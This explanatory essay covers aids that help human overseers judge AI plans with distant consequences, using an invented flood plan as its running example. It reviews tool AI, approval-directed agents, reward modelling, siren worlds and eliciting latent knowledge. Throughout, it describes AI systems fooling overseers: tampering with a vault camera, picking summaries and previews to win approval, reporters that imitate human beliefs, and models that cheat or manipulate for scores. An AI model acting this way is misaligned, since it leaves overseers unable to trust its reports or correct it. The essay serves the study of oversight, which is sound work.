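# Helping people judge plans with distant consequences: narratives, simulations, step-by-step plans and worst cases

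## Why distant consequences are hard to judge, and four proposed aids

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of a person reading what the system proposes to do and approving or rejecting it. This works when the person can foresee the consequences, but it works badly when they lie decades ahead, fall on strangers, or depend on technical details that only a specialist could put together. Researchers have proposed four aids for such cases: telling concrete stories about the consequences, simulating outcomes, dividing the plan into small steps, and having an opponent present its worst case. An aid is useful if it helps people tell bad plans from good ones, not if it merely makes them like plans more or less.

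### An invented flood plan

In this invented case, a region of two million people asks an AI system, the planner, to cut its flood losses. The planner returns a twelve-step plan: raise the embankments in five places, cut a straight channel through four bends in the river, drain two wetlands, and hand the running of the sluice gates to a private contractor. The plan saves the region $40 million a year. One official, the overseer, has to approve or reject it.

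A town of 9,000 people lies downstream, just outside the region. Water that used to spread over the wetlands now reaches the town quickly, carrying silt that used to settle upstream. The silt raises the riverbed a little every year. From year 15 the river floods the town regularly, which costs $55 million a year. Each of the twelve steps adds only about 3 centimetres to the flood peak at the town, which is within the 5 centimetres the rules allow per step. Together the steps add 36 centimetres, but the town's flood wall has only 30 centimetres of spare height.

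This counts as a bad plan because from year 15 it destroys more than it saves, and the people it harms get nothing in return and had no say. Over the first fifty years the region gains $2,000 million and the town loses $1,980 million, so an appraisal that stops at year 50 still shows a small surplus. But each resident of the region gains only $20 a year, while each person in the town loses about $6,100 a year from year 15.

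### Distance, large numbers and intermediaries

Part of the difficulty is that the twelve small rises in the water level are on twelve different pages, and the overseer has no particular reason to add them up. But even if the planner's report contains a line about the town, the overseer might read past it, and psychologists have proposed several reasons why.

Distance is one reason these consequences are hard to judge. Construal level theory holds that people think about things more abstractly the further away those things seem in time, space, social difference or likelihood. People might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of two people's love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The town is remote from the overseer in all four ways, so on this theory the overseer would think of its floods as "downstream effects" and hardly at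 all as wet floors.

The early experiments found large effects. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, reran two of them and added two similar ones, with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. Participants imagined everyday actions as near or distant (such as tomorrow or next year) and chose between a description of how one does each action and a description of why. For locking a door, the options were putting a key in the lock and securing the house. The original experiment on time found an effect of d = 0.92, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The new estimate was 0.08, a difference between the groups of about a third of one answer on a nineteen-item questionnaire. The effect for space fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the effect for likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had an effect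 in the direction opposite to the one predicted, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people finding the abstract "why" descriptions more flattering.

Defenders of the theory dispute this result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, attributes it to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance, and reports a new experiment that found an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues had tested some of these explanations. Dropping the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check left the estimate for time at 0.08. They also found no sign that the effects varied with language or grew with stronger manipulations of distance. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference report from a separate project, found that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies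 failed to replicate. An effect of time may well exist, but it looks far too small to explain why an official would overlook a flooded town.

A second problem would remain even if the theory were right, because thinking abstractly about a harm is different from excusing it. The theory predicts that people judge distant wrongs more harshly, because they give more weight to general values and less to circumstances. Gong and Medin, in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite: abstract thinking reduced moral outrage. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated the original experiments and found that distance in time had no systematic effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*. Physical distance may have a different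 effect. In a study described by Kara-Yakoubian (2026) in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, people were less willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good when that person felt physically close.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that feeling grows more slowly than the number of lives at stake, much as a light four times as intense looks only about twice as bright. They call this psychophysical numbing. In the first experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), 54 students compared aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students favoured the programme in the smaller camp. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives there, although nearly all of them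 had just agreed that the two programmes would save the same number.

That experiment has not replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated it three times and found a preference for the large camp each time. They also repeated the second experiment from the original paper twice and found numbing both times, once as strong as in the original and once much weaker.

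In the first experiment, people weighed each camp against a road-building or jobs programme. In the second, they rated one camp at a time and saw percentages. A water-purification plane would raise the share of a small camp's need that was met from 5% to 50%, or that of a large camp from 5% to 7%, and would keep about 1,500 people alive in either case. Ziano and colleagues list this difference in how people compared the options among the possible causes, without settling on it. If it is the cause, the overseer's judgement of the flood plan will depend a good deal on whether they read that it harms 9,000 people or less than half of one per cent of the people along the river.

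The stronger claim that compassion shrinks as victims multiply has less support. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), 1,177 Americans read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, and those who read about eight felt more compassion. By contrast, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's brain-scan study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), reports weaker responses as the number of people in danger rises. UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that responses to money at risk rose with the sum. But weaker brain responses don't necessarily lead to worse decisions, and no one in either experiment was asked to approve a plan.

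The evidence on indirect harm is stronger. In 2002 Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found that people think it less wrong to cause harm as a by-product than to cause it directly. In one of their cases, an official breaks the rules to keep a former drinker from getting the next available liver. He can either lower that patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. The patient loses the liver either way, but more people condemn the first method. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated this experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans and found the effect in both groups, at about two-thirds of its original size. The floods in the invented town are this kind of by-product, since nobody in the region wants them.

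Distant consequences also come about through other people's actions. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, studied harm that one party causes through another. In one version of their story, a drug company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller firm, which raises the price to $15. On a 10-point scale of how unethical the company's conduct was, people who read only one version gave it 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though the sale hurt patients more. People who read both versions side by side rated the sale as worse. The same reversal appeared in a story about toxic waste and another about a polluting power plant.

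A further pair of experiments, in which the price rose to $9 in every version, partly explains why comparison made such a difference. Readers who saw one version at a time judged the sale only slightly more harshly when the text added that the company had known what the buyer would do, and the difference could have been chance. Readers who saw all the versions together judged a knowing sale as severely as a direct price rise, and went easier on the company only where its knowledge was unclear. Comparison seems to have drawn their attention to what the company knew, which ought to matter. But comparison does not always help. Royzman and Baron's participants also saw both options together, with equal harm in each, and still preferred the indirect one.

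An overseer usually sees one plan at a time. In the flood plan, a contractor opens the gates and a river does the damage, so the region that ordered the work is not visibly tied to either. This indirectness is the best-supported of the proposed explanations, but none of the experiments involved a plan from an AI system. They also measured how severely people judge a harm they have just read about, not whether people would have noticed the harm by themselves.

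### What the four aids would display

An overseer can therefore go wrong by not knowing about the town, or by knowing and not caring enough. The four aids differ in which of these problems they address. Stories and simulations are both previews, meaning depictions of a plan's consequences shown before anyone carries it out.

A narrative describes the consequences as events in the lives of particular people. For the flood plan, it might follow a shopkeeper in the town in year 18, who carries stock upstairs for the third time that winter and can no longer get insurance. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* sets out the idea behind using stories, which is that feelings respond to images and narratives and are fairly insensitive to numbers. Whether vivid accounts make judgement more accurate is a separate question with its own evidence. Somebody also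 has to choose whose life to describe, and an entirely true story about a family in the region, dry and better off in year 5, could leave out the town entirely.

A simulation computes the outcome instead of narrating it. The planner, or another system, runs the plan through a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, and shows the overseer the result as a map, a film or a table of losses by year. A good simulation would show the town flooding in year 15. A flawed one might miss the flood because the map ends at the regional border or the run stops at year 10. The hardest failure to spot would be a world model that doesn't capture how silt builds up, because the simulation would still show the town in full detail in year 15, but dry.

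Decomposition divides a plan into steps small enough to check one at a time. The overseer, or twelve different specialists, would check each embankment, each cut through a bend, each wetland and the contract for the gates. This works well for catching an embankment in the wrong place or a contract with no penalty clause. But it could miss the flood, because every step passes, at 3 centimetres against a limit of 5. The flood is a cumulative violation, a harm that arises only from several steps together. To find it, someone has to add up the effects of the steps and follow the total past the border.

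In the remaining aid, an opponent presents the plan's worst case. The opponent may be a critic (an AI system that points out flaws in another system's output) or one side in a debate, where two AI systems argue opposite cases before a less capable judge. A capable opponent would find the town and describe a severe storm in year 20 that tops the flood wall at night. A less capable one, or one that uses the planner's own model of the river, might instead warn of a burst embankment inside the region, which is more dramatic but far less likely. Also, almost any plan for a river has a frightening worst case, including plans that harm nobody, so an overseer who sees one every time learns little about which plan to reject.

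The two kinds of preview also rely on the assumption that people's reactions to them can be trusted. Critics of moral intuition reject this assumption for plans as unfamiliar as these.

### Detection and persuasion

An aid can change an overseer's decisions through detection or persuasion. Detection means making bad plans easier to tell from good ones. Persuasion means making the overseer more or less willing to approve good and bad plans alike, which includes persuading people to be more careful about all plans.

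Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from H, the share of bad plans that overseers reject, and F, the share of good plans they reject. Suppose the flood plan has a harmless version that leaves the wetlands alone and floods nobody. Rejecting the flood plan raises H, and rejecting the harmless version raises F.

Now imagine that every plan arouses some amount of suspicion. Bad plans arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer rejects any plan whose suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and c gives the position of the threshold:

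d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% becomes about −1, and 98% becomes about 2. A d′ of zero means that overseers reject good and bad plans at the same rate. A positive c means that they need a lot of suspicion before they reject anything, and a negative c means that they reject readily. (The d of the psychology experiments above is a different measure, the gap between two groups of people.)

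Suppose overseers without an aid reject 50% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. With an aid, they reject 70% of bad plans but also 22% of good ones. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an aid that raises H to 70% and leaves F at 10%.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50% | 10% | 0 | −1.282 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Aid that raises suspicion | 70% | 22% | 0.524 | −0.772 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
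| Aid that improves detection | 70% | 10% | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

In the second row, d′ has hardly moved, and nearly the whole change is in c. The overseers have become more suspicious but no better at telling plans apart. Telling them to be stricter could have produced the same result without any aid.

Simpler measures would hide this. The gap between H and F grows from 40 percentage points to 48, and if half of all plans are bad, the share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 74%. If only one plan in ten is bad, that share falls, because out of 1,000 plans the suspicious overseers stop 20 more bad ones but reject 108 more good ones. That might be worthwhile if each bad plan would flood a town. But it would still be a choice about how cautious to be, and d′ separates that choice from whether the overseers learned anything from the aid.

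The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and z has no finite value for a rate of 0% or 100%, so small experiments need a correction. A larger practical problem is that computing d′ requires good plans as well as bad ones, and many experiments on moral judgement include only bad conduct. Paharia and colleagues ran one such experiment, with a warning much like an opponent's. Before rating the company that sold its drug rights, some participants read that it might have done so to avoid bad publicity. They judged its conduct more harshly (5.42 out of 10) than participants who read about the motive only after giving their rating (4.40). The company had known what the buyer would do, and the experiment included no company that sold its rights in good faith for comparison. It therefore gives a rough measure of the warning's effect on H, but not on F.

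## The view that these aids restore human judgement

The most hopeful view of the four aids is that they help people notice harms they would otherwise miss. On this view, an official who approves the flood plan has a sound conscience but overlooked the town, and would have rejected the plan if someone had shown them what happens there. Nobody seems to have defended all four aids together on these grounds, but several proposals from the 2010s share the idea. Most of them began as answers to the separate question of how much an advanced AI should do without asking anyone.

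### Reporting a plan before acting on it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that such a system need not act at all. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his terms, an "agent" computes which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then carries that action out. A "tool" makes the same computation but, instead of acting, reports the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that score well.

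Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change a setting to get another. The program isn't designed to maximise anything by getting the user to accept a route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery. He acknowledged that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but a person would still decide what to do with the answer.

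If the planner worked as a tool, it would print a report with the twelve steps of the flood plan and list the silt at the town among the intermediate outcomes. The overseer might also find in it the version that leaves the wetlands alone. All of this depends on how good the report is, and Stuart Armstrong replied in *Tools versus agents* that producing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

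Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all software did. That expectation has held up poorly. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company's Claude models now write almost all of its research code and run standard experimental procedures mostly on their own.

An agent can also describe its plan before acting. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues long-range aims by itself. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading group notes on the book, Bostrom suggested that a genie or a sovereign could have a preview function that describes what it will do. Grace doubted that this would help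 if the AI was wrong about people's values and didn't know which details would bother them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, describes a genie below *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. The genie takes short-term objectives from people and tries to avoid unnecessary side effects. Before acting, it describes its plan and the probable consequences and waits for people to check them. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that the user must be able to verify the plan by asking further questions. The official could ask who lives downstream and what the river will do there in year 20.

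That is better than a fixed report if the official thinks of the question. Yudkowsky thought such a genie was plausibly much easier to build safely than a sovereign, partly because it doesn't have to forecast the distant future. He left that forecasting to the humans, but the official failed to connect this year's embankments to a flood in year 15.

### Approval in place of goals

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposes an AI that chooses actions by how much its overseer would approve of them. An agent called Arthur estimates the rating that an overseer called Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

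The drawback is that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano's answer was to make Hugh stronger. Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so the Hugh in Arthur's calculations can spend hours on each decision and have assistants, powerful computers and even the benefit of hindsight. The aids serve the same purpose, since anything that helps Hugh see where a plan leads also lets Arthur choose better plans.

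In a later note on Arbital, Christiano called this design and others "act-based" because they all follow a user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done now as a means to something else. These designs account for long-term value through the user, who endorses a step partly because of what it leads to. Researchers have since tried training agents on such step-by-step approval.

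Christiano expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and someone notices. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

Another argument concerns when a plan is rated. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 reassessment, takes it from Abram Demski. A system that maximises the rating it will eventually receive can gain by brainwashing the rater. If the system instead scores each plan by the rater's current views, the brainwashing plan scores badly and the system drops it. The reassessment keeps this idea but rejects the algorithms Christiano hoped to implement it with. It also repeats Demski's worry that today's rater has no useful opinion of a plan that relies on concepts nobody has explained to them yet.

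Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. Christiano proposes that ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If Hugh gives needless caution 0.999 and a collapse 0, driving still scores 0.99, but staying put scores about 0.999, so Arthur stays. An overseer who can only answer yes or no can't convey how much worse a collapse is than needless caution.

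### Helpers for the judge

Leike, Krueger and colleagues made the case for human judgement most explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person rates outcomes, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and an agent learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly. People can then train agents to do tasks that people can't do themselves.

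They thought that people need help to judge some things, including machine code, folded proteins and actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. For these they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which an agent that has learned an easier task helps a person evaluate the next agent's work. Someone training an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, could have a helper that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. Most educated people could do those jobs, so they can also judge whether the helper does them well.

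For the flood plan, one helper might add up the water levels, another might follow the silt, and a third might list everyone whose risk of flooding changes. Leike and colleagues warn that the set of questions has to be complete, because if nobody assesses something, an agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. If no helper looks past the regional border, nobody assesses the plan's effects on the town. Leike and colleagues suggest that another agent could look for omissions, and leave open whether small errors by the helpers grow as the chain gets longer.

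### The argument as four premises

These proposals differ a good deal as engineering, but the case for the aids that emerges from them has four premises:

1. People's values are sound enough that they would reject most bad plans if they understood them.
2. What people lack is information about the consequences.
3. Someone can put that information into a form that people can use.
4. Judging a plan is easier than making one.

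If all four hold, aids should raise d′. The drug-price experiments by Paharia and colleagues give the argument some support, since changing the display was enough to change readers' verdict.

Of these aids, narratives depend most on people having sound values. A story about the shopkeeper may add few facts to a table of losses, so it helps only if the concern it arouses is a good guide. Simulations help mainly when people lack information. An official who already knows what would happen to the town, and still thinks the plan is worth it, will learn little from a film of the flood.

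An opponent's worst case depends mainly on the information being available in a usable form. The planner's report already includes all twelve rises in the water level, and the opponent has to turn them into one claim that the official can check. Decomposition depends on judging being easier than planning, since each specialist has to assess a step that they might not have been able to design. It also assumes that good judgements of the parts add up to a good judgement of the whole.

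### A round trip and a river

Leike and colleagues illustrate the claim that judging is easier with an example from computer science. On a map of 20 towns, with roads between some of them, the task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, and every known method of finding a route can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns. But anyone can check a proposed route by ticking off 20 towns and 20 roads. A valid route proves that a round trip exists, so the checker doesn't have to trust whoever found it.

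Many mathematical proofs are like this, because a reader or a computer can check each line without being able to think of it. Mathematics is also where AI has recently advanced fastest, probably in part because checking is easy. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano argued the advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade.

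Other tasks are easier to do than to judge. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a signature, which is easier to write than to tell from a forgery. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since anyone can verify them but only the key holder can make them. Leike himself claimed that academic research is easier to judge than to do, which leaves open whether the same is true of river engineering.

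Part of the flood plan is like the round trip. Once somebody puts the numbers side by side, the official needs only a few seconds to add up the twelve rises in water level and compare the total with the wall's spare height.

The silt is harder to judge. To confirm that regular floods begin in year 15, the official has to forecast how the riverbed will rise, just as the planner did. Judging this part of the plan is therefore about as hard as making it, and possibly harder, since the planner has a model of the river and the official may not. Waiting for results doesn't help. By the end of year 14 the region has saved $560 million and the town has lost nothing, so someone rating the plan by its outcomes would give it full marks just before the damage starts.

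Confirming a harm also differs from confirming that there is none. The round trip has the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that some x passes the check φ. A safe plan has the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that some plan x passes the check against every objection y. Leike and colleagues use formulas of this second kind to describe what one extra layer of help could achieve. One agent proposes x, another responds with y, and the person only has to check the two together.

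This makes the official's job much smaller. "The wall has only 30 centimetres to spare" is an objection that anyone can check. But if the objection turns out to be wrong, the official can't conclude that the plan is safe unless the helper would have found a better objection had there been one. Debate is one attempt to ensure that the helper would find it.

Readers of the 2026 reassessment of approval-directed agents disagreed about how hard such plans are to judge. One said that other people find long-horizon strategy much harder to judge than mathematics. Another replied that a strategy either reaches its goals or doesn't, and that people can test one in a tabletop exercise. That seems right for a plan whose main risk is how rivals or allies will react, because people can play those parts. In an exercise about the flood plan, someone would have to decide how the river behaves, and that person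 would need to know about silt.

### Where its authors stand in 2026

Leike is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, but he has narrowed what he asks of human judges. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear standard of success and made little progress. Their best guess is that the tasks for which they have reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve.

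He now plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and let it work on the harder problem. He argues that human researchers could still follow its work because alignment research is their own field. A reader objected that such research involves too many small judgement calls to check, and that closely related models would tend to get the same ones wrong. The plan is also little help to the official, who is not a specialist in rivers.

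Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes in passing.

Christiano has become much more worried. He told BetaKit that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

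## The view that they give the planner new ways to persuade

Critics of tool AI raised a similar concern about the reports it would write, long before anyone had trained the models that worry Christiano. If an overseer's approval decides which plans go ahead, anything that influences the overseer's impression also influences what happens. A story or film could expose a bad plan, but it could also help persuade the overseer to approve one. Most versions of this argument don't assume that the planner wants to deceive people, and these can apply even to reports in which every sentence is true.

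### Why a summary is hard to check

Karnofsky's tool would list its options and let a person choose. If asked to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the person would pick the cure. In his 2012 reply, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong objected that a real plan would be a list of instructions, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. Nobody can tell from such a list whether the plan would cure people or kill them, so the person has to rely on a summary, and a plan that kills everyone could be summarized as "cure all humans".

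The outcome then depends on the tool's standard for a good summary, and Armstrong found problems with the obvious ones. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan can meet the standard by altering people's minds so that they agree. If the standard is an objective list of things to cover, the search may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, such as people's freedom to run their own lives. People also can't simply train the tool by rating its summaries, because they don't know what the tool is summarizing. They could rate summaries of small problems with known answers, but success there doesn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect everyone.

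Armstrong also considered what happens if people can stop a plan halfway. People would soon stop a plan that began by killing people one at a time, so a tool that took their reactions into account would rank it low. But the same tool would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. The flood plan is like this by accident, because the wetlands are long gone by the time the town begins to flood.

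Some of Armstrong's readers questioned whether a tool would take people's reactions into account. One argued that it would only report which plans would work best if someone carried them out. Another pointed out that this depends on what the score measures. If a bridge plan's score includes the chance that the operators will read the list and build the bridge, a more persuasive description earns a higher score. Unlike Google Maps, a language model that learns from users' ratings has an incentive to flatter them.

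Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, also from 2012, focused on the explanation. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program whose last line reports the best action, and Yudkowsky thought this line hid another search. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. A useful explanation has to select from them, so the program needs some measure of which explanation is best for the listener, and explaining becomes another action chosen for its effect.

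If explanations are scored by how much the listener likes the predicted outcome, a false one may score best. Scoring them by how accurate the listener's beliefs become could also fail, as Yudkowsky showed with an example borrowed from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system accurately predicts that the patient will soon die, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

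The aids give a planner more choices about how to present a plan. There are few ways to present a figure in a table of losses, but a planner making a film has to choose a street, a season and a family, and many different films of the same plan would be accurate.

In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace doubts the value of previews for a reason unrelated to persuasion. If a well-meaning genie knew that people would hate some feature of its plan, it would change the plan. The future is far too big to describe in full, so a preview helps mainly when the genie suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure. A planner that considers only the region's losses has no such suspicion about the town, so it would leave the town out of the film, as it did when counting the costs.

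### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In a later thought experiment, Armstrong imagined an evil superintelligence confined so well that it can only choose which possible future worlds to show people. If they approve a world, it comes about through steps the AI has described honestly. Such an AI would offer them a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. This world might seem strange and a little frightening at first, but on closer inspection confirm the viewers' deepest ideas about a good life, including some they had never put into words. The suffering could stay hidden because a whole future is far too complicated to inspect fully, even with every question and test people can think of.

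If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search through possible worlds will find them even without an evil AI running it. They may be rare, since a world needs extra machinery to hide its horrors, and plenty of good worlds would pass inspection too. But Armstrong saw another danger in what he called marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil. They rank highest because everything in them serves to pass inspection, which leaves little room for being good. He compared a world of happy people with a world of puppets whose owner can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets score higher because happy people don't spend their days proving to an unseen observer that they are happy.

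A search that ranks worlds by how well they pass inspection will put a marketing world at the top, even if nobody designed one. The flood plan could come about in the same way. If the planner drew up a thousand plans and ranked them by how much they save the region, plans that push water over the border would rise in the ranking, because the region's accounts don't include the town. This could happen even if the planner didn't intend to flood the town or know that it exists.

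Armstrong argued that adding checks doesn't solve the problem. If worlds have to pass a summary, then an automated test, then a human inspection, the search will find the worlds that are best at passing all three. That seems right for an unlimited search, but a real planner considers a limited number of plans, and if the checks miss different flaws, fewer bad plans will pass all of them.

### The diamond in the vault

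An overseer who distrusts a preview could ask the planner whether the preview is accurate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained why the answer might not help. In their example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search looks for actions whose predicted video the model would rate highly.

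Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the predicted video. That works until the search finds actions that put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after the real one is gone. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

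The predictor must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera, or it couldn't have predicted the picture. So they considered adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope it also answers the hard ones honestly.

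Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the easy cases the person is right, so both give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, which is when the overseer needs the reporter. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies them.

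The official in the flood example might ask whether the town will flood in year 20. If the planner's model of the river includes the silt, a direct translator would answer yes. A human simulator would work out what an official is likely to conclude from the report, and answer no.

### Attempts to get honest answers

The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, invited solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal won a prize if it survived the counterexamples the center had already listed, but the center then found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

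In one proposal's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although hardly anything has changed in the room. Training could perhaps penalise such jumps, but an honest reporter might have to jump and be penalised too. This would happen if the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, because inserting the word "not" is a small change that reverses the facts.

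The Alignment Research Center next tried asking why the diamond appears on camera. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that the diamond normally appears because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake, the picture is the same but this explanation no longer holds. An overseer could reject the plan on those grounds without understanding the theft. But the method needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations inside a large network.

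Progress on that has been slow. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour from its workings more efficiently than by testing it on random inputs, as its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one of the center's researchers wrote that the search for abnormal reasons was "mostly on the back burner". He also described the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem that the center has neglected.

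*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why better ratings alone can't guarantee that a system reports its own beliefs. If the raters' mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible in training imitates the raters instead. Even if the raters make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may still produce an imitator. The result doesn't show that imitators are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the system.

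Experiments of that kind are more encouraging. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes language models that Mallen and colleagues trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. That paper and *Split Personality Training* (2026) both report that simple probes of the models' internal activity could find the correct knowledge even when the output was wrong. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could check their probes in a way that nobody can when the question is what a town will be like in year 20.

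Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling a model how reliable its rater is. They trained a small model to judge one-digit sums, rewarded it for agreeing with users, and labelled each example with how easily the rater was swayed. They then told the model that its rater couldn't be swayed at all, a setting that was not used in training. It accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The method might also teach a model to imitate a more careful person, who could still overlook the silt.

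Anthropic still classed eliciting latent knowledge as a hard-to-supervise task in 2026, unlike the many alignment failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

The vault example shows that training on human ratings could reward a plan for looking good. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that this happens under certain conditions. They assumed that raters comparing a system's behaviors see only part of what it has done, form beliefs about the rest, and tend to prefer whichever behavior they believe is better. This assumption is generous, because real raters are less rational.

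A policy, written π, is a system's rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the average true value of what it brings about, and J_obs(π) is the average value that raters would expect from what they see. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which they overestimate the results, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻(π) is the same for underestimates. It follows that

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Training on the ratings favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues defined two ways in which it can go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

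- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The system looks better partly because people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower but J is also lower. The system corrects people's doubts about it, at too high a price.

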